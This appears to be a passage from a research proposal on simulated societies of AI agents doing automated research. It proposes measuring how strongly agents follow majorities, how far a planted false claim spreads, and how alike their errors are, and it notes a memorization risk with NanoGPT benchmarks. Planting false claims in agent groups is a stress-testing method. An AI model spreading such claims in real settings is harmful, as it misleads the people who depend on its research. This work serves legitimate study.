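To connect this with the social simulations, the researchers would first run cheap tests on the same models to measure how strongly agents follow a majority, how far a planted false claim spreads and how similar the agents' errors are. Five models and three ways of communicating would give 15 kinds of group. The researchers could then check whether the groups that follow majorities most strongly also concentrate on one line of research, and whether a false experimental result persists longest in the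 groups where the planted claim spread furthest. If the cheap tests predicted these outcomes, a developer could use them to reject a bad design before paying for a large project. If they didn't, there would be little reason to use social simulations to predict how an AI research organization would behave.

The researchers could also start with an open society that has little more than a research problem and add the features from the table one at a time: first a shared goal, then a hidden test, a common notebook and a manager. A large jump in productivity after one addition would show which missing feature had made the simulated societies look so unproductive.

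NanoGPT may be a poor choice, because people have published many ways to speed it up and a model may have memorized them. A newly written problem of similar size would be safer. Any exponent from such an experiment would still come from training runs that take minutes, so it would probably be too high for research where one run takes weeks.
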